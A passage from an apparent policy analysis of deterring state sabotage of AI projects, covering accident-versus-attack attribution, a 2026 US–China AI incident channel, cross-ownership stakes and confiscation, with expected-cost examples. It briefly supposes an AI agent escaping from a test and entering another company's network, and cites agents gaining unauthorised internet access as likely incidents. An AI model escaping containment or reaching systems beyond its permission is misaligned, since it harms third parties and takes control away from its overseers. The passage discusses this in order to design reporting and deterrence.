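Victims will probably punish accidents less harshly than attacks, so a saboteur can expect to lose less from retaliation if the sabotage could pass for an accident. In the starting case of the earlier example, the victim had a 50% chance of identifying the attacker, and the expected loss from retaliation was 5. Suppose the victim must also show that the attack was deliberate, and can do so in only two out of five cases where it identifies the source. The chance of punishment then drops to 20%, and the expected loss to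 2.

Governments could hold each other responsible for any damage caused by AI agents from their territory, whether or not it was intended. This would remove the excuse that the damage was an accident and give states a reason to supervise their AI companies. But it would also impose economic penalties for real accidents, which could start the kind of dispute that trade is supposed to prevent. Requiring compensation for accidents, with heavier penalties for concealing them, seems more sensible.

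Countries can also benefit from each other's AI. In the Hugging Face case, a Chinese model helped contain the incident, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). A country that gets help like this has some reason not to damage the company that makes the model. But if the company has already released the model for download, existing users can keep running it after an attack on the company, so the country has less to lose.

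### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a Trump-Xi summit in Washington, the White House announced regular talks on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The Chinese text scheduled the next exchange for November, the American text "by November". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

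The channel could help with the problem of accidents. If an American agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese company's network, Washington could warn Beijing before Chinese investigators concluded it was an attack. A government that said nothing and later blamed an accident would be less believable. So the channel might make deliberate sabotage slightly easier to identify, even though that isn't its stated purpose.

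The channel can only pass on what governments know. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require big AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. He thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's higher threshold, many intrusions into an AI company would not be reported through the channel.

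Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A channel seems much better suited to accidents. A government that had sabotaged a training run wouldn't report it, and might send a false accident report as cover. The victim might not want to report it either, because its main rival would learn which project had failed and how much the victim knew. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

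Little progress was visible by late November. On 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would guard against misunderstanding and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

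Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI. The next day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but he did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would happen, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). No public statement showed that the channel was in use.

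### When shared stakes would deter

Shared stakes could still protect some AI projects, but only if the attacker would suffer a real loss. The attacker's stake would have to be large compared with what it could gain from sabotage, hard to sell quietly, and likely to keep its value in a crisis. A small, easily sold holding owned by a state investment fund wouldn't be enough. The leaders who approve covert operations would have to know about the stake, and each rival would need one in the other's projects.

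For economic ties to deter sabotage, attackers would have to expect investigators to catch them. AI companies could keep secure records of their training runs and separate copies of their work, so that investigators could compare what happened with what should have happened. Outside experts whom both countries trusted would make a finding harder to dismiss as propaganda, although companies would be reluctant to show their most valuable secrets to anyone. Prompt reports of escaped AI agents would also help investigators rule out more accidental causes.

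The victim would also need a response it could carry out without doing itself too much harm. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says the United States lacks a clear strategy for deterring attacks on its AI industry. It recommends credible commitments to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a state steals a model or attacks AI infrastructure. It suggests keeping the detailed plan mostly secret and publishing a shorter, less specific warning. Such commitments could be hard to keep if the attacker controlled rare earths or other goods the victim needed, as the shelved sanctions over Salt Typhoon suggest.

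With cross-ownership, the victim's government could impose a cheaper penalty by confiscating the attacker's shares. In the example with a 20% stake, the shares would be worth 192 after the attack. If the attacker has a 10% chance of being identified, the threat of losing them adds about 19 to its expected cost, raising it from 9 to about 28. That would be just enough to deter even the attacker that fears domination, whose benefit was 26.

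If the victim confiscated the attacker's investments, the attacker's government might retaliate by seizing the victim's investments in its own country. Foreign investors would also stay away if they thought a host government might invent an attack to take their shares. Confiscation would therefore have to wait for an independent finding of sabotage, which would be difficult to get if the only visible sign was a training run that had gone badly.
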